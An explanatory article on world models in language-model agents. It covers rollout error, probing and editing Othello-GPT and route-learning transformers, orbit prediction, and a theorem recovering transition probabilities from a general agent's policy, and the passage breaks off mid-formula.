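# World models in language-model agents: when internal representations can replace a simulator

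## What a world model is, and what it means for a language model to have one

A world model is anything that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. A chess program contains one because it can work out the position a move leads to before making the move. An agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, needs a way to predict the results whenever trying an action for real is slow, expensive or impossible to undo. Many agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop for acting. Such an agent can consult a separate simulator of its environment, and it can also rely on what the language model learned in training about how doors, file systems and shops behave. How often that learned knowledge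 is enough is an open question.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and act on the best of them. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward. Sutton's Dyna programs learned a "world model" from experience and practised on it between real actions.

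### A room with three keys

An agent is in a room with a locked door and red, blue and green keys on hooks beside it. Only the red key fits. The agent can carry one key at a time and has four actions: take red, take blue, take green, and turn the lock. Taking a key returns the one in hand to its hook. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. In this room, that is which key the agent holds, if any, or that the door is open, which ends the episode. The transition function, T(s, a), gives the next state for each state s and action a. The room is small enough to write out T in full.

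| Key in hand | take red | take blue | take green | turn the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | red | blue | green | none |
| red | red | blue | green | door open |
| blue | red | blue | green | blue |
| green | red | blue | green | green |

So T(red, turn) = door open, while T(blue, turn) = blue, meaning the state doesn't change. If the lock were stiff and the red key worked only nine times in ten, the table would need probabilities. These are written P(s' | s, a), the probability of the next state s' given the current state s and action a, and P(door open | red, turn) would be 0.9.

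After each action the agent receives an observation, which may carry less information than the state. Suppose the room is dark and the agent gets one line of text per action. After a failed attempt, the line is "The lock does not turn", whether the agent is holding the blue key or the green one. This is partial observation, and the agent has to infer the state from its earlier actions and observations. Text environments nearly always work this way. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a household game in which the text never mentions what a closed drawer contains, although the contents affect what can happen next. The agent does not see the transition table either. In the framework of *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), two rooms with the same keys and different locks are two environments, and the agent must infer from its history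 which one it is in.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, given its history and its goal. "Try each key from left to right until the door opens" is a policy, and it involves no prediction. A rollout is a sequence of predicted steps in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. If the agent starts empty-handed, the plan "take blue, turn, take red, turn" produces the rollout "holding blue, holding blue, holding red, door open". The plan "take red, turn" opens the door in two steps. An agent that can run both rollouts can choose between the plans without touching a key.

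### Four ways to predict

Someone who knows the room can write the table as a program. This hand-written simulator is right wherever its author was right and takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to know the rules and write them down.

A learned dynamics model is built from recorded transitions rather than written by hand. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict future states, usually in a compressed numerical form. Its predictions are unreliable where there are few recordings. For example, if nobody ever carried the green key to the door, the data doesn't determine T(green, turn), and the network's prediction is a guess. Sutton kept the learned model in a table and filled such gaps by assumption. In one version, he assumed that any action the program had never tried would leave the state unchanged.

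A language-model agent can also write its own simulator as a program, called an executable world model. After the blue key fails, for example, the agent might write a short function in which the red and green keys open the door, run it against the record of everything that has happened so far, and correct the function when a later attempt contradicts it. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that symbolic form makes an environment's rules open to inspection and change, whereas a neural network holds regularities implicitly, spread through its architecture and training.

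A language model can also predict the result of an action without running a simulator. Asked what will happen if it turns the lock with the blue key, it can draw on its weights, which reflect many stories, manuals and game transcripts about keys, and on its context, the text of the episode so far, which may show that the blue key has already failed. An implicit world model is this kind of knowledge of an environment's dynamics, which exists only in weights, activations or context, with no separate component to run. A hand-written program, a learned dynamics model and a program the agent writes are all explicit simulators, which an engineer or a search algorithm can run and check apart from the agent's choice of action.

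One language model can fill several of these roles. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the Reasoning via Planning framework, in which the same language model proposes actions and predicts the resulting states, while a tree search explores the possible sequences. When predicting states, the model is a language world model, meaning a language model that simulates an environment by outputting the next observation as text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a function from the system prompt, the interaction history and the current action to the next observation.

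Zhu explains why a single network can do both jobs. The transcript of an episode alternates between observations and actions. A network that learns to continue such transcripts is learning a policy at the points where an action comes next, and a world model at the points where an observation comes next. With h for the history, g for the goal, a for the action and o' for the next observation, the joint probability splits into two factors:

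P(a, o' | h, g) = P(a | h, g) × P(o' | h, a, g)

The left factor is the policy and the right factor is the world model. Zhu cautions that ordinary pretraining on text does not guarantee that the world model is reliable for unfamiliar actions or over long interactions.

### Why the term is loose

Researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators, game-playing systems and representations inside a network. Chu and colleagues note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether an agent performs better with it, so two papers can both report strong progress and still be impossible to compare. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to compressed models of how the physical world changes, which would exclude a model of a room that exists only as text.

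The sharpest disagreement concerns lookup tables. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask whether a network's internal activity represents the current state in a form that some simple function can read out. They do not require the network to predict the results of actions, and they do not consider perfect prediction sufficient. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game, because most disputes are really about whether good performance will extend to unfamiliar cases, and a stored list does not extend to any. A planner could still use such a table. Replacing a simulator therefore depends on the network's predictions, and its internal activity matters as evidence of how far those predictions will hold.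 Some roboticists, including Rodney Brooks, have doubted that agents need such models at all. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his line that "the world is its own best model."

### Five tests

An implicit world model can replace a simulator to the extent that it predicts single steps accurately, produces rollouts that stay correct, correctly answers questions about actions not taken, is useful for making decisions, and adapts when the rules change. Chu and colleagues make most of these distinctions in their classification, and they stress that a model can pass one test and fail another.

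Fidelity is how closely a model's predicted observations match those of the real environment. To measure it for one step, the experimenter gives the model a true history and an action, then compares its prediction with the observation that actually followed. Li, Wang and colleagues count exact matches, which is a strict standard because it treats "The lock does not turn" and "The lock won't budge" as different even though they describe the same event.

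A consistency ratio measures how well rollouts in the world model carry over to the real environment. An agent acts inside the world model, and the experimenters replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of those replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start. If an agent escapes the real room in 80 of 100 episodes, and the actions it chose inside the model open the real door in 72 of 100, the ratio is 0.9.

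High one-step accuracy does not guarantee an accurate long rollout, because errors compound. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99 and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a 50-step rollout with no mistakes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Over 100 steps, it is about 0.37. For a 90% chance of getting all 50 steps right, the model would need an accuracy of about 0.998 per step.

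Independence is only a first approximation, because mistakes may cluster in certain episodes. If a model is perfect in half of all episodes and errs on 2 percent of steps in the other half, its average accuracy is still 0.99 per step, but the chance of a clean 50-step rollout rises to about 0.68. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the independent figure as an upper bound on the ground that correlated errors can only lower success, but in this example they raise it.

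Steps also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the reliability of a long text depends on roughly 5 to 10 percent of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model outputs one by one), and that the number of these tokens need not grow in proportion to the text's length. The same reasoning could apply to rollouts. If five of 50 steps are hard, with accuracy 0.9, and the rest are certain to be right, the average accuracy is again 0.99 and the chance of an error-free run is 0.59, much as before. But if the next 50 steps are all easy, the chance stays at 0.59 instead of falling to 0.37. The paper's argument combines other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its error rates together on one benchmark.

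When a model makes a mistake during a rollout, the wrong state becomes the input to its next prediction. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted a fabricated fact in a model's description of the state and tracked its effect. The falsehood persisted in step-by-step rollout. Its effect faded when the model instead read the whole action sequence at once and wrote a list of small edits to the starting state, which ordinary code then applied.

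In some environments, errors correct themselves. In the room, "take red" leads to the same state from every row of the table, so it corrects any false belief about which key is in hand. In physical systems, errors can grow or shrink. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of one motion-prediction model grew exponentially with rollout length, yet on a task with a spinning object the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual bound for numerical states. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and one step of the dynamics can stretch the gap between two states by a factor L greater than 1, the error after H steps can reach roughly ε × L^H / (L − 1). With L = 1.1 and 50 steps, that is more than a thousand times ε. A common defence is to execute only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again, so that no decision relies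 only on a long chain of predictions.

A model can accurately predict the results of what people usually do and still be wrong about other actions. If every visitor in a set of recordings took the red key, a predictor that always outputs "door open" after a turn of the lock would match the recordings perfectly but be wrong about the blue key. The test is to change the action and see whether the prediction changes in the right way. Wang and colleagues ran such a comparison, and only their model's predictions responded to future actions to a statistically significant degree; the alternatives showed no sensitivity, or sensitivity in the wrong direction. Quanta Magazine reports a similar weakness in a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets at random.

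A world model can be accurate without being useful for decisions. Suppose a model of the room has 15 of its 16 table entries right, a fidelity of 94 percent, but wrongly predicts that turning the lock with empty hands opens the door. A planner looking for the shortest way out will choose that action every time, because the model predicts escape in one step instead of two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. A model that is wrong about the blue and green keys but right about the red one, however, is all the agent needs. Zhu therefore recommends judging world models by how well they support planning as well as by their predictions. Sutton did this in a maze of 54 squares. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the program generally found the best route by its fourth trip from start to goal, far sooner than the version that learned only from real steps.

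Finally, a locksmith may refit the door for the blue key. An environment whose transition function changes over time is nonstationary, and a world model for it has to detect the failed prediction, find the entry at fault and keep the correction. In an executable world model, the correction is an edit to one line. In an implicit one, it may exist only in the context, next to older lines in which the red key worked, and it is lost with that context unless the harness saves it. Such a patch is enough for a single visit to the room, but because it may not last, Chu and colleagues do not count it as true revision. They require a lasting fix that has passed checks.

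Sutton trained the Dyna programs in a maze and then blocked the short path. Two versions found the longer path after about 800 steps, while an earlier design earned almost no further reward. Some changes, however, don't make any predictions fail. In another maze, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the old route intact, so every prediction the programs had been relying on was still correct. Only the version that received a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The bonus slightly lowered its rate of reward for as long as the maze stayed the same.

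## What probes find inside transformers trained on board games and orbits

Board games are a good place to look for an implicit world model because a few lines of code can compute the true state after any sequence of moves, and researchers can compare that state with what goes on inside a network. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that learned to continue records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares played. Because one move can change discs on the far side of the board, working out the position requires following the whole game.

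### Reading the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares that a player can fill had its own token, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It received no rules and no board, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another version, trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

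To see whether the network kept track of the position, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, on its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Each probe took the activations at one layer after a sequence of moves and labelled each square black, white or empty. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations for each label, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

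A nonlinear probe might succeed by computing the position itself from traces of the moves in the activations, since the moves determine the position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about this experiment, but the poor result on the untrained network makes it less likely. Even if the trained network computes the position, it may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nothing the pond does depends on the word.

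### Editing the board

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and measured how the predictions changed. They gave the network a partial game, chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves and would otherwise partly undo the change. If the altered position had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves, counting every wrong inclusion and every omission. The edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered position, from 2.68 to 0.12.

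Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the moves in the input stayed the same. If the network had been predicting moves from some other feature of the game record, changing the board represented in its activations would not have made it predict the legal moves of a different position. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorised the right moves for them. The intervention reduced the average error on these positions from 2.59 to 0.06.

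Because linear probes had done badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked on the same network once the labels were changed. Their probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is, and reached 99.6 percent accuracy, against about 75 percent for "black", "white" and "empty". A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so the activations that represent it change with every move, and a fixed linear probe can't track them. The black and white probe did about as well as one that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random, which would score about 76 percent because roughly 53 percent of squares are empty.

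The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector, the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", to the activations at each layer. With this edit, there were 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it. Li and colleagues had needed a step-by-step search through the activations, so the search itself might have produced the effect. That is much less likely with one fixed vector for each square and label.

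The network's internal board does not account for all of its predictions. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed late-game predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors per position. The researchers suspect that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

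### Other networks and other rules

The finding has held up in other networks. Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in a single-layer transformer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the newer Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Instead of training probes, they used a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's, and the aligned activations were very similar. This suggests that different models learn much the same internal layout. It is weaker evidence than changing a model's predictions by editing its activations, because activations can match across models without affecting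 any model's predictions.

Two other results from the same study matter for planning. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between about 3 and 6 percent. Independent errors of 0.1 percent per move would have given about 0.2 percent, so the second prediction was much harder than the first. Earlier training on ordinary language also tended to increase errors. When trained on all the championship games, GPT-2 made illegal predictions 13.6 percent of the time with earlier text training and 5.6 percent without it.

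The edits test only part of what a simulator needs. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game by its starting board, a validation rule that lists the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after a move. The update rule is the transition function, T(s, a). Changing a disc and checking the predicted moves shows that the network applies the validation rule to its represented board. This provides much less evidence about the update rule, and Chawla and colleagues distinguish a representation of the state from a model that predicts forward.

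There is also some evidence about the update rule. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Removing it from the activations changed the predicted moves, though less cleanly than editing the board did. Chawla and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of Othello and an altered version of it, such as one that deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The networks predicted moves almost perfectly in both games. They represented both games' boards in much the same way, so a probe fitted to one game could edit boards in the other nearly as well as the other game's own probe. When an opening was legal in both games but led to different boards, the researchers could control which game's rules the network applied by changing activations in the middle layers.

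In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules themselves. Their linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. They left causal tests for later, so the objection about the pond still applies to these probes. They also found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. Error rates that count only the top prediction miss this. Sampling a move from the network's probabilities at that point would break the rules about once in 14 tries.

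### A map of Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves well and still keep poor track of the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of Connect-4 played on a grid 1,000 rows tall until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore proposed two tests that go beyond the next move. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, after two sequences that lead to different states, the network accepts continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

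They applied the tests to transformers that had learned taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns by compass direction. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with altered street lengths, and some from random walks. All produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time, and linear probes could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations with more than 90 percent accuracy. But on the compression test, where a perfect score is 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

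The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
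| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The collapse under a few detours that Quanta Magazine reported therefore occurred in the networks trained on efficient routes. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept producing near-perfect games after forced moves, while one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the forced moves began. Random behaviour probably teaches more because it includes moves and situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid.

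Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the network trained on random walks. The map contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They found a vector for nearly every intersection, and they could move the taxi on the network's internal map by subtracting one intersection's vector and adding another's. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

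They also tested the transition function, which maps an intersection and a turn to the next intersection. They inserted an intersection's vector into the activations, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 percent. So the network had learned most of these transitions.

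The wrong turns came mostly from errors in the taxi's position on that map. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their vectors overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such states made up 0.1 percent of training states but 5.4 percent of states in the researchers' stress test. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct intersection's vector during the ride, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on a harsh version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

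The earlier conclusion still holds for the network trained on shortest routes, where the researchers could reliably read only 12.7 percent of intersections from the activations. A network can give wrong directions because it has lost track of the taxi's location or because it never learned the map. A program that reports the taxi's current intersection might help in the first case, but it would not help much in the second.

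### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a harder test because a hidden mechanism, gravity, produces the visible states. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Newton later explained them by gravity, F = G m₁m₂ / r², where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

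The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new, smaller task) to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not include distance. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions yielded Newton's law in all five samples, so the data contained enough information to find the law. A much smaller test of three general-purpose models from 2025 also gave mostly poor results, though the prompt did not say that the numbers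 to predict were forces.

These experiments apply the researchers' more general method, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when it has little data. The probe measures whether a network extrapolates as if the true state were what mattered. Unlike Li and colleagues' probe, it does not read activations.

In the Othello version, the researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They then record its labels for other sequences and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. Two numbers summarise the result. The bias towards respecting state, R-IB, measures how often two sequences that lead to the same board receive the same label. The bias towards distinguishing state, D-IB, measures how often sequences that lead to different boards receive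 different labels. If m(x) is the network's label for sequence x, and φ(x) is the board it leads to, then before rescaling:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x') | φ(x) = φ(x'))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x') | φ(x) ≠ φ(x'))

Vafa and colleagues rescale R-IB and D-IB so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a learner that extrapolates purely from the board. The two scores have to be read together, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers instead checked whether the network's extrapolations were similar when the Newtonian states were similar, and found little relation.

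On Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game did not make the network more likely to generalise from the board. The trained network tended to treat two boards alike when they allowed the same next moves, which is the distinction next-move prediction rewards.

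This is consistent with the editing experiments, which show that the network uses a represented board to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the same board guides what the network learns next from a few examples. The board was also useful for some new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which player had more discs, the transformer with earlier Othello training reached 95.6 percent accuracy, against 75.4 percent for the one without it.

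In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens start with random vectors, so neighbouring bins have unrelated vectors at first. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the best linear readout of true coordinates from the token vectors reached an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared in this readout as four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such distorted coordinates.

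Using fewer bins gave a better map but coarser positions. Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoided this problem, but small errors grew during rollouts until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training helped the network recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, networks using plain coordinates predicted orbits better than networks using tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

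Even then, the networks did not settle on Newton's approach unless they had very little history to work from. For short time steps, two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

An orbiting body's acceleration comes from gravity and depends on its current position. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, linear probes could read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the probes could now read the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The network with more history also predicted future positions more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

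The evidence that a network computes Newtonian forces is still limited. It comes from probes rather than edits, and in the simplified data the sun's mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' solar systems, the network would also have had to infer the masses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

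The ellipse was the better choice for predicting an undisturbed planet, but the simulations contained no actions. If a spacecraft fires its engine, it moves onto a new ellipse, which its past positions alone do not determine. The force law determines the new ellipse once the push is known. A network can therefore represent the state and predict it well without representing the mechanism that moves it, but an agent needs that mechanism when its own actions change the path.

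Most of these networks were small and learned a single domain from complete, error-free records. A general language model is also trained on physics textbooks and can write out Newton's law, regardless of what its activations encode about orbits. But its training data probably resembles the championship games and shortest routes more than the random ones, in that people mostly write about actions somebody had a reason to take and rarely record what happens after other actions.

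## A theorem that general agents must contain a world model

Probes and edits show what particular networks have learned. Other research reasons from behaviour to work out what any capable agent must have learned, whatever its architecture. If an agent can reach many different goals in an environment, its choices may reveal a lot about how that environment works.

Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that agents do not need a model, because all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action. A robot at a door can look at the door and react, and what it sees is more accurate and up to date than any stored description. Later work has largely supported him, because some model-free agents, which learn a policy directly instead of planning with a separate world model, now handle a wide range of tasks.

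*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can compute an approximate transition function from it. The current version (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is titled *General agents contain world models*. "Contain" is more accurate, because the proof shows that the information is in the policy but not that the agent uses it.

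### What the theorem assumes

The environment must meet five conditions:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action.
- The transition function never changes.
- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other state.
- The agent observes the whole state.

The room with three keys fails the fourth condition because opening the door ends the episode. Suppose instead that, once the door is open, any action shuts it and returns the agent to the room without a key. Suppose also that the lock is stiff, so the red key works nine times in ten.

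A simple goal requires one of a set of acceptable states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent can also receive a sequence of these subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

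The agent's policy must be deterministic, so that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. It must also satisfy a regret bound, which requires its chance of success on every goal of depth up to n to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 80 percent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about the agent, such as a particular training method or consistent preferences.

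Under these conditions, and for n greater than 1, the estimate P̂ that an experimenter can compute from the policy satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of a transition, P(s' | s, a). For the red key, P is 0.9, and the bound works out as follows.

| Maximum goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
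| 201 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| 2,001 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

At depth 3, we can tell from a good agent's policy only that the red key works more than about 58 percent of the time. At depth 2,001, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability to within 0.03. The bound is less useful for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible.

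When P is exactly 0 or 1, the error bound is zero at any depth above 1, mostly because the regret bound is so strict. An agent with δ below 1 can never choose an impossible goal when a possible one is available. A single such mistake raises δ to 1, at which point the theorem no longer gives a guarantee.

### Recovering a probability from choices

The procedure works by offering the agent pairs of goals and seeing which it prefers. To learn how often the red key opens the door, the experimenter offers an empty-handed agent a choice:

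- LOW: turn the lock now. Then, in ten tries with the red key, open the door at most k times.
- HIGH: take the blue key now. Then, in ten tries with the red key, open the door more than k times.

The agent's first move only signals which goal it is pursuing. The agent cannot influence the lock and can always get back to the red key, so its best chance of success depends only on how many times the lock is likely to open in ten tries. The binomial distribution gives these chances.

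| k | Best chance for LOW | Best chance for HIGH | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | HIGH |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | HIGH |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | LOW |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | LOW |

The experimenter raises k from 0 and notes the value at which the agent's first action changes. An optimal agent switches to LOW at k = 9, so the estimate is 9/10. The experimenter doesn't need to touch the lock or have the agent carry out either goal. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state rebuilds the whole transition table.

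A less capable agent may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it could still choose HIGH at k = 9, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It would then switch at k = 10, giving an estimate of 1.0. More tries make the estimate more accurate because the outcomes cluster more tightly around the true rate. Each try adds two subgoals, to turn the lock with the red key and to get the required result, so ten tries plus the opening move make a goal of depth 21.

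LOW and HIGH are awkward goals because each stands for a long list of acceptable sequences, and together they cover all 1,024 possible results of ten tries. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that choices between two sequences are enough to estimate the success rate. An experimenter could ask the agent whether it would rather open the door r times in a row or have the lock stick once. If the success rate is 0.9, 21 openings in a row are slightly more likely than one failure, and 22 are slightly less likely. An optimal agent that switches between 21 and 22 therefore reveals that the rate is between about 0.897 and 0.901. For these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

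The theorem does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent is holding the red key and its goal is for the door to be open at the next step. It should turn the lock whether the key works nine times in ten or one time in ten, because no other action can open the door. Its choices therefore reveal which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind is compatible with any value, from 0 to 1, of any single transition probability. Longer goals avoid this problem because the same unknown probability affects both options, and changing the number of repetitions reveals where the two are equally good.

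### Agents that are good at some things

The theorem requires the regret bound to hold for every goal it uses, but real agents do better on some goals than others. Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents given between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked reasonably well, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. With goals of depth up to 600, the average error was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000.

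Asking harder questions did little to make up for an agent's limited experience. For agents with 500 steps, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. The agents built explicit world models from their experience and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent has, but not whether an agent without a separate model would develop one.

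Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent could satisfy the regret bound at every depth. They proved that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal policy that chooses actions from only the current state and goal will violate the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound over subgoals, as errors do over a rollout. This does not contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. The proof also covers only policies that ignore their history, whereas a language-model agent can read its earlier steps in its context.

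Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time instead. They use goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition probability, and require the agent to do well only on those. For δ below 0.5, the error is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

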